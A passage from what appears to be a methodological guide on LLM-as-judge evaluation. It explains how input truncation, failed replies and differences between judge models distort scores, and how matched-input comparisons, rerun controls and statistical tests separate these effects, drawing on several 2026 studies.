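The rate limit still cut off 16% of gpt-oss-20b's reviews, which the program still counted as acceptances. The other two reviewers had no such failures. Gpt-oss-20b rejected 27 of the 48 wrong solutions, or 56%, which Tanveer treats as a minimum. If all 16 failed reviews were of wrong solutions and would have rejected them, the figure would be 90%, higher than the 85% for the model that reviewed its own work.

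The same rule may have hidden false rejections. Gpt-oss-20b rejected only one of the 52 correct solutions, while the self-reviewing model rejected 18. If every failed review was of a correct solution and would have rejected it, gpt-oss-20b's total would be 17, and its clearest advantage would almost disappear. Both cases are extreme, and they can't both be true. Still, a failure rate of 16% for one judge and zero for another leaves a wide range of possible results.

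### When the text was cut before judging

Giving the judge an exact copy of the text doesn't help if the text was already damaged. *The Test Oracle Problem in Synthetic LLM-as-Judge Corpora* (Ballı, 2026) asked three judges to choose the accurate answer from pairs in which the other answer was false. The English pairs came from an existing test set, and DeepSeek wrote the Turkish ones. GLM, a model from Z.ai, chose correctly in 96% of the English pairs but only 64% of the Turkish ones, which looked like a serious weakness in Turkish.

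DeepSeek's Turkish answers averaged about two words because the program limited them to five tokens. That limit was meant for the judges, which only had to reply "A" or "B". Gemini's answers came through separate code without the limit and averaged about 45 words.

Several standard checks made the false result more convincing. The gap persisted when Ballı increased the sample from 50 pairs to 500, and GLM's training data was a plausible explanation. GLM was 100% accurate on Turkish pairs written by Gemini, but 61% accurate on a set of 200 pairs written by DeepSeek. Ballı first interpreted this difference as an interaction between the model that wrote the answers and the model that judged them.

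Reading DeepSeek's answers revealed the fault. In 81.0% of the pairs, the false answer was only a broken-off opening phrase, such as the Turkish for "of course". In another 12.2%, it was identical to the accurate answer, so the judge had no basis for choosing. The rest were other fragments. Ballı raised the limit to 300 tokens and told DeepSeek to leave out opening phrases. The share of usable false answers rose from zero to 98.8%, and GLM chose correctly in all 80 pairs of the new test.

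All three judges had received the same damaged text. On the original Turkish pairs, Gemini scored 99% and DeepSeek 85%, so a comparison on identical inputs would have shown a large judge effect but given little evidence of how the judges handle undamaged answers. The stop reasons for DeepSeek's answers should have exposed the problem, and their average length would have too, but saved prompts and matching hashes would not.

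Ballı recommends reading 15 to 20 texts from each source before calculating any results. If a fraction p of the texts is faulty, the number needed to find at least one with probability C is:

n ≥ ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − p)

To have a 99% chance of finding at least one faulty text, a reader needs to check 13 randomly chosen texts if 30% are faulty, 44 if 10% are, and 459 if only 1% are, so rare cuts need an automatic check. With long reports, a reader can begin by looking at where each report starts and ends in the saved prompt.

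### What to publish

*Impossible Code, Barely Changed Score* (Fetanat, 2026) shows why these records matter later. Fetanat repeated an evaluation of code-writing models on 421 programming problems. For one model, the share of answers that were empty or not valid Python rose from 0.42% in the original run to 66.90% in the repeat. The judge's score, based on whether it approved at least one of 32 answers to a problem, fell only from 96.67% to 93.95%.

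Fetanat could not separate the effect of the changed answers from a possible change in the judging. The cause of the damaged code remains unknown because the original records were incomplete. Fetanat also could not confirm that the saved verdicts for the damaged models belonged to the right answers. Storing a hash of the answer beside each verdict would have made that check easy. Fetanat recommends keeping the answers, the judge's inputs and verdicts, the settings, and hashes of the model files.

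For long reports, the published record can be short:

- the exact version of each judge, with its provider, context window and output limit
- the prompt template and every length limit on reports, sources and logs, including which part of the text each limit removes
- the number of reports cut and the average and largest share removed, for each judge and graded system
- the stop reasons for the reports and for the judges' replies
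- the number of refused, empty, unfinished and unreadable replies, and the score or verdict the program assigned to them
- the saved prompts and raw replies, or their hashes if the texts are confidential

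## Comparing judges on identical inputs

If the saved prompts show that two judges received different text, the evaluator can't tell from the existing scores how the judges differ. The evaluator has to score the reports again, giving both judges the same text. This matched-input comparison measures the judge effect.

### Running the comparison

1. Freeze the reports. Save one final version of each and compute its hash, so that nobody edits or regenerates a report between judges.
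2. Convert each report to plain text once and save the result. If every judge's script does its own conversion, one judge may get a readable table and another a string of numbers.
3. Build one prompt per report, with the same rubric, task, sources and output format, and send it to every judge in a new conversation.
4. Give the judges the same output limit and, where possible, the same settings and surrounding software.
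5. Have each judge score every report several times.
6. Subtract one judge's score from the other's for each report, then average the differences.

In a pairwise comparison, the order of the two texts is part of the input. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) tested the effect of order on LLMBar, a set of 419 pairs designed to mislead judges. Swapping the order changed 14.7% of the verdicts from MiniMax-M2.7 and 32.0% of those from Qwen3-1.7B, a small model. Every judge should therefore evaluate each pair in both orders.

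Scoring the same input repeatedly shows how much a judge's scores vary by chance. Averaging those scores reduces the variation but doesn't correct errors that the judge makes every time. When Yang and colleagues took a majority vote over several replies from Qwen3-1.7B, its accuracy on LLMBar rose only from 0.463 with one reply to 0.482 with five, because the replies mostly shared the same errors.

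Failed replies can also leave two judges with different sets of reports. In the dental-coaching study by DeShong and colleagues, the judge Gemma-4-31B-it gave completeness scores to only 30 of the 35 truncated answers, so its average covers fewer answers than the other judges' averages. Excluding the unscored answers for every judge would make the sets match again.

Dropping a few failed replies usually does little harm. *Inside the Unfair Judge* defends this by noting that fewer than 3% of replies failed for any judge, and that the causes were similar whether or not the researchers had altered the text. If 3% of reports are missing and would have scored 2 points lower than the rest, leaving them out raises the average by 0.06 points. But a comparison of two judges loses every report that either one failed to score, which could be 6% of them.

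### Where to cut the text

Judges with the same token limit can receive different inputs, because models divide text into tokens differently. Suppose one judge's tokenizer averages 1.3 tokens per word and another's averages 1.5. With a limit of 5,000 tokens, the first judge receives about 3,850 words of a long report and the second about 3,330. The extra 500 or so words could include the whole limitations section.

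The evaluator should instead choose a point in the text itself, such as the 20,000th character or the end of a section, cut each report there once, save the result, and send it to every judge. A character limit is easy to automate but can fall in the middle of a sentence or table. Cutting at the end of a section makes it clearer which criteria the cut affects. *Judging the Judges* (2026) used a compromise in a test with five judges, shortening 25 answers to roughly 40% of their length but cutting only between sentences.

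A prompt cut at the same character position for every judge must still fit every judge, so the evaluator should count its tokens with each judge's tokenizer. In *COMPLEXIF*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026) did this for the models they were testing. They formatted and tokenized each prompt as each family of open-weight models would receive it, and removed the 26 of 2,243 tasks that were too long for any family.

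What comes before the cut also matters. Leo, Min and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded Revision vs. Prior Injection*, asked four models to revise patent claims that an examiner had rejected. They gave every model at most the first 8,000 characters of the examiner's explanation, which shortened 80 of the 100 explanations (the median full length was 13,448 characters). A separate list of the rejected claims, the legal grounds and the cited documents came before the explanation and was never cut. A program scored the revisions instead of an LLM judge, but the same arrangement would protect a rubric or reference answer in a judge's prompt.

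### When one judge's context window is too small

Suppose judge A can read every report whole and judge B can't. The evaluator can truncate the reports for both judges, keep only the reports that both can read whole, or split every report into parts.

Giving both judges the same cut reports shows how their scores differ on those reports. In the earlier invented example, this would measure the 9-point judge effect on cut reports but not the 2-point effect on full reports. It keeps every report in the sample, but it removes more text from long reports than from short ones. This option suits an evaluator who expects to keep cutting reports in the same way.

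Keeping only the reports that fit within both judges' input limits shows how the judges differ on complete reports of limited length. But it excludes the longest reports, and perhaps most of one system's reports. For example, a 5,000-token limit would keep all of system P's 4,000-token reports but none of system Q's 9,000-token reports. The evaluator can't correct for this by assuming that judges get worse as reports get longer, because Chen and colleagues found no consistent relationship between length and accuracy.

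In the code study by Mittal and colleagues, each judge's "fit" group contained different prompts. Using only prompts that fit all six short-window judges would have improved the comparison by giving those judges the same inputs, though it would have covered only short prompts.

The evaluator should report how many texts this leaves out and how they differ from the rest. The patent study is a good example, although its texts were missing because a program couldn't parse some of the models' revisions. Leo and colleagues tested whether showing a model past amendments made it use more stock phrases. They had set a threshold of 0.2 extra phrases per 1,000 characters, and the largest increase, for GPT-4o-mini, was exactly 0.20. The parsing failures fell on different cases for each model, so they repeated the calculation with the 65 cases that parsed for all four models under every condition. The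 largest increase was then 0.10, and the conclusion that no model showed a detectable effect held.

The overall parsing rate was 97.4%, but the common subset lost 35 of the 100 cases because it included only cases that parsed for every model and condition. The failures resembled the full sample in most respects. For example, rejections for obviousness made up 40% of the failures and 36% of the sample. The largest difference was in one technology area, which accounted for 25% of the failures and 14% of the sample.

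A common subset can also be too small to use. Only 20 examiner explanations fit within the 8,000-character limit, so Leo and colleagues declined to draw a conclusion from them. They had reason to be cautious, because GPT-5.4 had appeared to add 0.84 stock phrases per 1,000 characters in a trial with 10 results per condition, but with 300 results the change was −0.12.

Splitting every report at the same section boundaries keeps every report in full. Both judges score each part, and the evaluator combines each judge's part scores with the same formula, perhaps weighting them by length. This shows how the judges differ when they read a report in pieces, but not how well either would notice that a table on page 20 contradicts the summary on page 1, unless the table and summary are in the same part. Splitting also removes any advantage A gains from reading the whole report at once, which may be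 the reason for paying for A.

### Two judges and two inputs

A matched comparison on one version of the reports, full or truncated, measures the judge effect for that version only. To measure both effects and their interaction, the evaluator needs each judge to score both versions. Judge B must therefore be able to read the full reports, either because a script imposed the original limit or because a variant of B has a larger context window. Before using such a variant, the evaluator should test whether it and the original B give similar scores to reports that fit both windows, since only then can it count as the same judge.

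Suppose the four invented scores (72 and 61 from A, 70 and 52 from B) are averages over 40 reports, with three repeats:

40 reports × 2 judges × 2 inputs × 3 repeats = 480 calls

The evaluator first averages the three repeats, which leaves four scores per report. Subtracting B's score on the full report from A's gives 40 differences with an average of 2. If their standard deviation, a measure of how widely they spread, is 8, the 95% interval is:

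mean ± t × standard deviation / √n = 2 ± 2.02 × 8 / √40 = 2 ± 2.6

Here n is the number of reports, and t is a multiplier that depends on n. The same formula works for the other effects. The evaluator calculates the interaction for each report as the points B loses from the cut minus the points A loses.

| Effect | Average | Standard deviation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| A minus B, full reports | 2 | 8 | −0.6 to 4.6 |
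| A minus B, cut reports | 9 | 10 | 5.8 to 12.2 |
| Interaction | 7 | 12 | 3.2 to 10.8 |

Subtracting in the opposite order gives an interaction of −7, with an interval of −10.8 to −3.2, so anyone publishing the figure should state the order. The results show that A scores cut reports higher than B does, and that cutting lowers B's scores more than A's. On full reports, the judges could score equally, or A could score almost 5 points higher. About 64 reports would reduce the margin of error on that difference to 2 points, and about 250 would reduce it to 1.

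Taking the difference between A's and B's scores on each report makes these intervals much narrower, because it removes the variation caused by some reports being better than others. If scores for different reports had a standard deviation of 15, treating A's and B's scores as two unrelated groups would widen the margin on full reports from 2.6 points to 6.7.

Scoring 40 reports three times each is not equivalent to scoring 120 different reports. An evaluator who treated the repeats as separate reports and used the same standard deviation would get an interval of about 0.6 to 3.4 for full reports, and would wrongly conclude that A is more generous on them. When more reports are available, scoring them is usually a better use of the budget than adding repeats. If each judge's score for the same report varies between calls with a standard deviation of 4, scoring 120 reports once in each of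 the four combinations would reduce the margin from 2.6 points to about 1.7 with the same 480 calls. A small set of repeats is still necessary to measure the chance variation.

In *Thumb on the scale*, Epstein (2026) compared two judge models under two judging methods in a two-by-two design, and the interaction was larger than either separate effect. In a scripted wargame, players proposed actions and claimed a chance of success for each. A judge then set each action's difficulty, and the roll of a 20-sided die decided the outcome. Epstein had Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro rule again on 378 actions from nine games, keeping the original die rolls. Under one method, the judge started from the rulebook's difficulty and could adjust it, while under the other it set the difficulty freely. The judge's instructions are part of its input, so changing the method changed the input even though no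 text was missing.

| Average chance of success | Adjusts the rulebook | Decides freely |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 0.714 | 0.770 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.753 | 0.672 |
| Opus minus Gemini | −0.039 | 0.098 |

Opus was the stricter judge under one method and the more generous under the other. Averaged over both methods, it was more generous by only 0.03, and the choice of method changed the average by about 0.01. The interaction between judge and method explained 5.6% of the variation in the chance of success, compared with 1.0% for the judge alone and 0.2% for the method alone. Most of the rest came from differences between actions and from unexplained variation.

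The design can include more than two inputs, but the number of combinations grows quickly. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) varied four kinds of material a judge might receive, which makes 16 combinations if each is present or absent. Crossing them showed that the 0.322 increase in the share of errors the judge detected came entirely from access to the source.

### Related reports and yes/no verdicts

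The formula for the interval assumes that the 40 reports are independent. If they are really four systems' answers to ten questions, a judge's opinion of one question may affect four scores, and the formula will make the result look too precise. Resampling by task, also called a cluster bootstrap, allows for this. A program draws ten questions at random, putting each back after drawing it, so some can appear more than once and others not at all. For each question drawn, it includes all the scores from both judges, both inputs and every repeat. It calculates the effects, repeats the process perhaps 10,000 times, and takes the middle 95% of the results as the interval. With only ten questions, this interval will probably still be too narrow.

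For verdicts such as pass or fail, McNemar's test compares two judges on the same reports, using only those on which they disagree. If the judges are equally lenient, each disagreement is as likely to go one way as the other, like a coin toss. In the regrading of Into the Unknown described earlier, the disagreements split 7 to 1. A split at least that uneven would occur in about 7% of sets of eight coin tosses, so it is weak evidence that one configuration is more lenient. An evaluator with three repeats per judge can take each judge's majority verdict on each report before applying the test.

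McNemar's test detects a difference in leniency, but judges can be equally lenient and still disagree often. Epstein also compared the rulebook's decisions with a panel of four judges. The panel changed 40 of the 378 outcomes, 24 from failure to success and 16 from success to failure. This added 8 successes overall, and McNemar's test would give a probability of about 27% for a split at least that uneven if the rulebook and the panel were equally lenient. As with Pall's rejudged answers, most of the changes cancelled out in the overall rate.

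### Adding a single combination

An evaluator who has only A's score of 72 on full reports and B's score of 52 on cut ones may be able to run one more combination of judge and input, which takes 120 calls in this example.

If B can't read the full reports, the evaluator should have A score the exact text that B received. The difference between A's and B's scores on that text is the judge effect on cut reports (9 points), and the difference between A's scores on the full and cut reports is the input effect with A (11 points). This test is always possible when A has the larger context window.

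If a script caused the cut and B can read full reports, it is usually better to fix the script and have B score the full reports. This gives the judge effect on full reports (2 points) and the input effect with B (18 points).

Three combinations aren't enough to measure the interaction. An evaluator who assumed it was zero would add A's loss of 11 points to B's score of 52 and predict that B would give full reports 63, but in this example B gives them 70. If even 120 calls are too many, the evaluator can run the extra combination on a random sample of the reports and compare the judges on that sample. Choosing the shortest reports to save money would bring back the selection problem.

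### What matched comparisons have found

COMPLEXIF is a benchmark that tests whether models follow several instructions over a conversation. Xu and colleagues saved the responses of 14 models to 1,471 tasks and gave the same responses to three judges. A response passed only if it met every item in its rubric, and a program decided the items that didn't need a judge. These are the pass rates for all 14 models together and for five of them:

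| Graded model | Claude Opus 4.6 as judge (%) | GPT-5.5 as judge (%) | GPT-OSS 120B as judge (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 14 models | 68.1 | 61.2 | 64.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 82.0 | 73.3 | 74.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 76.8 | 68.1 | 69.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76.0 | 71.7 | 71.0 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 61.5 | 56.8 | 62.0 |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 55.3 | 48.0 | 55.5 |

The choice of judge changed a model's pass rate by 5.0 to 8.7 points. When Xu and colleagues averaged the three judges' scores, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored only 1.8 points higher than Sonnet 4.5. A reader comparing scores from two judges could easily mistake a change of judge for a model improvement several times larger than that.

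The judges ranked the models almost identically, with rank correlations of at least 0.97, where 1 means the same order. But a few close pairs swapped order depending on the judge. For example, Sonnet 4.6 led Gemini 3.1 Pro by 0.8 points with Opus as the judge and trailed it by 3.6 with GPT-5.5.

Agreement on individual rubric items was weaker than it first appears. Two judges gave the same verdict on 94% to 96% of items, but about 90% of items passed under any judge, so they would have agreed on roughly 85% by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

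kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The agreement score is 0 when two judges agree no more often than chance and 1 when they agree perfectly. The three pairs of judges scored between 0.53 and 0.64. Xu and colleagues suggest that disagreements average out over thousands of items, which would explain the stable ranking, but an evaluator with 40 reports can't count on that.

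The identical responses also allow a check for self-preference. GPT-OSS 120B gave its own responses a pass rate 2.8 points higher than the average from the other two judges. The gap was larger for two unrelated weak models, at 3.9 and 3.0 points, and GPT-OSS 120B gave the strongest models lower pass rates than the other judges did. It seems to score closer to the middle in general, and Xu and colleagues find no clear sign of self-preference.

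Unreadable verdicts are unlikely to explain the differences between judges. On 12 of the 14 models, they made up fewer than 0.05% of each judge's item verdicts, and Xu and colleagues counted them as failures. The judges did differ in temperature, the setting that controls randomness. GPT-5.5 ran at its default because it didn't accept another value, while the other two ran at zero.

Yang and colleagues tested whether larger or newer judge models are more accurate. They had four sizes of Qwen3, from 1.7 billion to 32 billion parameters, and four successive releases of MiniMax's M2 model judge the same answers. For each step up in size or release, they ran McNemar's test on three sets of answer pairs, using only the examples for which both judges returned a readable verdict. With 18 tests in total, one could look significant by chance.

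They therefore applied the Holm correction, which sets a stricter standard as the number of tests grows. For significance at the usual 5% level, the smallest of the 18 p-values must be below 0.05/18, or about 0.003, the next smallest below 0.05/17, and so on. Only the step from Qwen3-1.7B to Qwen3-4B was significant, on two of the three sets. On LLMBar, this step raised accuracy from 0.463 to 0.617. No step between MiniMax releases changed accuracy by more than 0.022, and none was significant even without the correction.

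The MiniMax releases may still not be interchangeable, since two equally accurate judges can make mistakes on different examples. Larger judges weren't always better. On PandaLM, a set of 894 pairs, the smallest version of Qwen3 had an accuracy of 0.779 and the largest had 0.769. Yang and colleagues leave unreadable verdicts out of their tests, and they recommend publishing how many there were and how the program handled them.

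Neither study shows how much of the disagreement between two judges would also appear if one judge scored the same text twice. Epstein measured this with a rerun control. A second run changed 2.9% of the outcomes for Opus and 6.1% for Gemini when the judges could only adjust the rulebook's difficulty, and 15.9% and 13.5% when they decided freely.

The average of the two rerun rates is the disagreement to expect from two judges that don't differ at all. For any one report, let p be the chance that judge A passes it on a single run and q the chance that B does. Then:

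disagreement between A and B = p(1 − q) + q(1 − p)

average rerun disagreement = p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)

disagreement between A and B − average rerun disagreement = (p − q)²

The remainder is zero if the judges have the same probability of passing the report, and it grows with the difference between their probabilities. Its average over all reports shows how far the judges differ beyond chance.

| Method | Outcomes changed by swapping judges | Average rerun disagreement | Remainder |
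|---|---|---|---|
| Adjusts the rulebook | 7.7% | 4.4% | 3.3 points |
| Decides freely | 17.5% | 14.7% | 2.8 points |

Without the reruns, swapping judges would seem to matter more than twice as much when they decide freely as when they follow the rulebook. With the reruns, the remaining effect is about 3 points under both methods. This estimate is uncertain because the data come from only nine games. Under the rulebook method, resampling by game gave an interval of 0.5 to 6.1 points, but a stricter calculation that left out one game at a time gave −0.2 to 6.8.

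The inputs weren't perfectly matched, because each judge also saw its own earlier rulings from the same game. The prompts could therefore differ after the first action, and part of the remainder may be an input effect. The reruns of Opus also used an agent harness, while the comparison with Gemini used direct calls to the model. Epstein had no correct answers to check against, so the study measures how often rulings change and can't show which judge was right.

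Epstein proposes that anyone who relies on a single judge should publish the share of individual rulings that change when another developer's model grades the same items, and the share that change when the original judge grades them again. For reports with numerical scores, an evaluator could publish the average absolute change in score per report for each comparison.

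## Measuring the effect of truncation with the judge held fixed

The truncated-input control measures how much truncation changed the scores, which a comparison of two judges on identical text doesn't show. The evaluator uses one judge to score the same reports both truncated and in full.

### The three runs

The control uses three sets of scores from the same judge:

1. The original run, in which the judge scored the cut reports.
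2. A rerun control, in which the judge scores exactly the same cut reports again.
3. A whole-text run, in which the judge scores the full reports.

The effect of truncation is the difference between the two new runs:

truncation effect = average score on whole reports − average score on the cut rerun

Suppose judge B from the invented example originally gave the cut reports 52. Some months later, the evaluator has B score both versions, and it gives the cut reports 54 and the whole reports 70. The effect of truncation is therefore 70 − 54 = 16 points. Subtracting the original 52 from 70 would give 18, but 2 of those points come from the rise in B's score for the same cut reports.

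The rerun on the truncated text is the right baseline because it differs from the whole-text run only in the missing text. Since the original run, the provider may have updated the model under the same name, or someone may have changed a setting. Evaluators also tend to look for truncation after a surprisingly low score, and a score that is low partly by chance will usually rise on any rerun. Both new runs include that rise, so subtracting one score from the other removes it.

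This comparison isolates the effect of truncation only if the evaluator changes nothing else. The safest method is to start from the saved prompts, replace the cut report with the whole one, and check that the hash of each rerun truncated prompt matches the original. The program should then send the two versions in random order over the same period. Longer input may make the judge reason longer and reach its output limit, so the evaluator should count failed replies separately for each version. With 40 reports and three repeats, the two new runs take 240 calls, and the interval formula for paired differences applies unchanged.

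The average change in score depends on which reports the test includes. If the limit cuts a quarter of the reports and lowers each of their scores by 16 points, a published average over all the reports falls by only 4 points. Including a few reports that fit within the limit is a useful check, because their two versions are identical and the average difference between their scores should be close to zero.

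### Why a temperature of zero does not replace the rerun

The rerun is needed even at temperature zero, because judges still change their verdicts at that setting, although a model should in principle give the same reply every time. In *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Pro compared 50 pairs of answers ten times each at temperature zero. On average, two runs differed on 6.4% of the pairs, and only 40 of the 50 pairs got the same verdict in all ten runs. The overall winner was still the same every time.

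The amount of variation between reruns depends on the judge, so an evaluator can't rely on a figure measured with a different one. According to *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), lowering the temperature from 1 to 0 reduced the rate of changed verdicts from 13.3% to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini, but only from 13.9% to 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) repeatedly scored 15 items from Thai bar-exam essays at temperature zero. The average standard deviation across repeats was 0.00 for Claude 4.6 Opus, 0.25 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 0.39 for GPT-5.4 Pro.

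For pass/fail verdicts, the evaluator should also run the judge twice on the whole reports. The evaluator should then subtract the average disagreement between repeat runs from the share of verdicts that differ between cut and whole reports, as in the comparison of two judges.

### Additional versions of the cut

The basic control measures the total effect of a particular cut, and other versions of the same reports can help explain that effect. The scores below continue the invented example, in which B gives the cut reports 54 and the whole reports 70.

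| Version | B's score | What it isolates |
|---|---|---|
| Same amount removed from the background section | 66 | Which text is missing, with the amount held constant |
| Half as much removed from the end | 68 | How the effect grows with the amount removed |
| Original cut, plus a note that text is missing | 60 | Whether B mistakes a cut report for an unfinished one |

Removing background lowers the score by 4 points, while removing the same amount of text from the end lowers it by 16. Both versions have the same length, so the 12-point difference depends on which text is missing. The next section covers deletion and padding tests, which separate the effect of length more fully.

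*The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* suggests that where the source is cut can matter more than how much is cut. In one test, a judge looked for errors in answers that another model had written from retrieved passages. It found 92.7% of the errors that human annotators had marked when it saw all the passages, and 90.8% when it saw only the three source sentences closest to each claim, about 11% of the source. False complaints rose slightly, from 3.36 to 3.73 per error-free answer. When the judge instead saw everything except those sentences, false complaints nearly tripled.

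Testing several cut lengths shows whether a higher limit would be enough. In the invented example, removing half as much text recovers 14 of the 16 lost points, so an evaluator might not need to pay for the judge to read the full text. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* found a similar pattern when a model revised its answers using a judge's feedback. The answers got worse, with a net change of −0.120, when the judge saw none of the task's requirements. They improved by 0.042 when it saw 63% of them and by 0.048 when it saw them all. The pattern won't hold for every report, since the verdict may depend on a single table near the end.

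The note about missing text tests another explanation, that B penalises reports for sections the program removed. B's score rises from 54 to 60 with the note, which suggests that it does. The other 10 points may reflect evidence that B needs and still lacks. The note should be factual, such as "The program removed the last 4,000 tokens of this report", and the rest of the prompt must agree with it. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) used a judge prompt for customer-service conversations that described the transcript as full even when the program had trimmed the middle and marked the gap.

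A note telling a judge that its input is incomplete can restore correct detections but also increase false alarms. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) asked judges to identify out-of-date documents from the documents' text and an incomplete record. The gaps in the record caused judges to miss cases they had caught from the text alone. After a warning that the record was incomplete, or a change that made it seem less authoritative, Gemini and GPT-5.5 recovered most or all of those cases. Claude recovered seven of the eight it had lost, too few for statistical significance. False alarms, which had fallen with the record, also returned to about their level without it. The only open-weight judge responded least. An evaluator who adds a note to truncated reports should therefore also test whole reports with a line stating that they are complete, to see whether such lines alone change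 the scores.

Without a note saying that text is missing, some judges may not react to the missing content at all. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) tested a judge of AI-written clinical notes whose prompt said that omissions were not errors. Deleting that line left the judge's score for distinguishing notes with omissions from notes without them at 0.505, where 0.5 is chance. Adding an instruction to report omissions raised the score to only 0.556, compared with 0.89 for problems in content that was present. A truncation effect near zero can therefore mean that the missing text was unimportant, or that the judge would not have noticed the gap even if the text were essential.

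### When the judge cannot take the whole report

The control requires a judge that can read the whole text. If a larger-context version of the same model is available and scores shorter reports similarly, the evaluator can use it for both new runs. Otherwise, the evaluator can get only a partial answer.

One option is to run the control on reports that fit within the judge's input limit. If the original limit removed 44% of each long report, the evaluator can remove 44% of each shorter one and compare the scores with and without the cut. The effect on longer reports may be larger or smaller.

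Another option is to raise the limit as far as the context window allows. Suppose the original limit was 5,000 tokens, the judge can take 30,000 tokens of report, and the reports run to 40,000. Scoring the reports at both lengths measures the effect of losing the text between tokens 5,000 and 30,000. It doesn't measure the effect of losing the last 10,000 tokens. Extending the trend to cover them would be a guess, because they might contain all of a report's stated limitations or its only serious error.

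Replacing the report with a summary or extracted notes also affects the judge's verdicts. In *Evidence Lock Before Commitment*, Singh (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 extract evidence from pairs of answers in one call, then choose between the answers in a second call that showed only the extracts. In the study, which covered 24,000 judgments across this and other procedures, agreement with human preferences was 4 to 6 percentage points lower than when the models extracted evidence and chose in a single call. The verdicts also depended more on the order of the answers. Extracting evidence did little harm when the judge could still see the answers, so the harm came from removing them.

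If the report fits in the judge's input but its sources don't, it makes sense to keep the report whole and select the source passages relevant to each claim. The test with 11% of the source supports this for checking factual claims, although the judge made more false complaints. It doesn't support selecting passages from the report itself, because organisation and depth can't be judged from a short list of sentences.

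### Why the effect may not carry over to another judge

A correction based on the effect measured with a large-context judge may be wrong for scores from a judge with a smaller context window. In the original invented example, correcting B's scores with A's loss would leave them 7 points too low.

Judges can respond quite differently to missing evidence. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) tested judges on 300 claims, replacing the relevant evidence with material written for other claims. A judge with 9 billion parameters still reached a verdict on 43 claims, while one with 27 billion did so on 21. The smaller judge was right on 27 of these and the larger on 17, perhaps because the models had learned the facts in training. A correction based on the larger judge would underestimate how often the smaller one reaches a verdict without the relevant evidence.

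The judges in the dental-coaching study by DeShong and colleagues also differed on relevance. Qwen3.8-27B gave the truncated answers an average score of 0.607, compared with 0.990 for other answers. Granite-4.2-30B's averages were 0.979 and 0.992. Truncation may not explain all of the gap for either judge.

*The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* found a more uniform effect when it removed source documents entirely. Three judges decided whether documents supported each of 1,100 claims. Their balanced accuracy, which weights supported and unsupported claims equally, was between 0.565 and 0.587 without the documents and between 0.775 and 0.795 with them, a gain of roughly 0.2 for each judge. The effect may have varied less because these judges had to choose one of two verdicts, while judges in the fact-checking study could decline to decide. An evaluator can't know in advance whether judges will react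 similarly, so each judge needs its own control.

### A truncation error that reversed a ranking

*Single-Round Vector RAG vs an LLM-Compiled Wiki* (Cochran, 2026) reports all three runs of the control. The study compared two systems for answering 13 questions about 24 research papers. One used retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), searching once for relevant passages and writing an answer from them. The other used an agent that browsed a linked wiki, which a model had already written from the papers, before answering. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote the answers for both.

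For one analysis, Claude Opus 4.7 also split each answer into separate factual claims. The judge, GPT-5.4, which Cochran calls the scorer, then read each claim with its cited passages and labelled the claim supported, partial, contradicted or unsupported. Because the judge never saw a whole report, the results bear most directly on checking a report's citations and don't show how a judge's overall grade changes when half a report is missing.

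The scoring script cut every cited passage to its first 1,500 characters, which the first version of the paper did not disclose. Retrieved passages were about 2,500 characters long, while excerpts from wiki pages were about 430. The cut therefore affected 128 of the 132 cited claims from the retrieval system and none of the 241 from the wiki.

Cochran had GPT-5.4 score the retrieval claims twice more, once with truncated passages and once with full passages. The wiki claims needed only one rerun because their passages were already full.

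| Run | Retrieval claims supported | Wiki claims supported | Retrieval minus wiki |
|---|---|---|---|
| First run, retrieval passages cut | 18.9% | 40.2% | −21.3 points |
| Rerun with the same inputs | 22.7% | 41.5% | −18.8 points |
| Rerun with full passages | 53.8% | 41.5% | +12.3 points |

The truncation effect for the retrieval system is the full-passage rate minus the rate on the rerun with the cut:

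53.8 − 22.7 = 31.1 points

Using the first run would give 34.9 points, which overstates the effect by 3.8. The wiki's passages never changed, so the effect changes the gap between the systems by the full 31.1 points, from a wiki lead of 18.8 to a retrieval lead of 12.3.

The baseline matters because nobody can confirm that the first scoring used the same version of the judge as the reruns. The first run recorded only the model's general name. According to the timestamps on the released files, it took place on 8 May 2026, while the retrieval reruns with and without the cut started about two minutes apart on 28 September. The three reruns together took 505 calls to the judge.

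The judge marked 30 of the 132 retrieval claims as supported on the rerun with truncated passages and 71 with full passages. Chance is unlikely to explain a change this large. Even if all 30 claims had lost their support with full passages and 71 others had gained it, the 95% interval for the increase would be about 31 ± 14 percentage points. This interval assumes the claims are independent, but they come from only 13 answers, so the true uncertainty could be greater.

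The individual verdicts show the same difference. Compared with the first run, 19 of the 132 retrieval verdicts (14%) changed on the rerun with the cut, and 57 (43%) changed with full passages. With identical inputs, 24 of the 241 wiki verdicts (10%) changed. The reruns let a reader estimate how many of the 57 changes to expect by chance.

Limiting retrieved passages to 1,500 characters removes about 40% of a typical passage, but it eliminated 58% of the supported verdicts. Losing a single sentence can leave a claim without support, so the share of text removed is a poor predictor of how many verdicts could change.

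In the first run, the wiki had the higher supported rate in all six question categories. Breaking down the results by category could not expose the error, because the same limit had cut retrieval passages in every category. With full passages, the retrieval system led in five of the six. Some categories had as few as 19 claims from one system, and Cochran treats the new pattern as descriptive only.

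The error also led to a false explanation. When GPT-5.4 separately graded whole answers with their full passages, it rated the retrieval system's answers to three single-fact questions as better grounded in their sources than the wiki's. The claim analysis, which used truncated passages, had found the reverse, with 5.3% of claims supported for retrieval and 51.9% for the wiki. To explain the disagreement, the first version of the paper suggested that wiki pages present evidence in a form that matches individual claims more closely. With full passages, the share of claims supported for retrieval on those questions rose to 36.8%. The two analyses still disagree, but much less, and Cochran withdrew the explanation.

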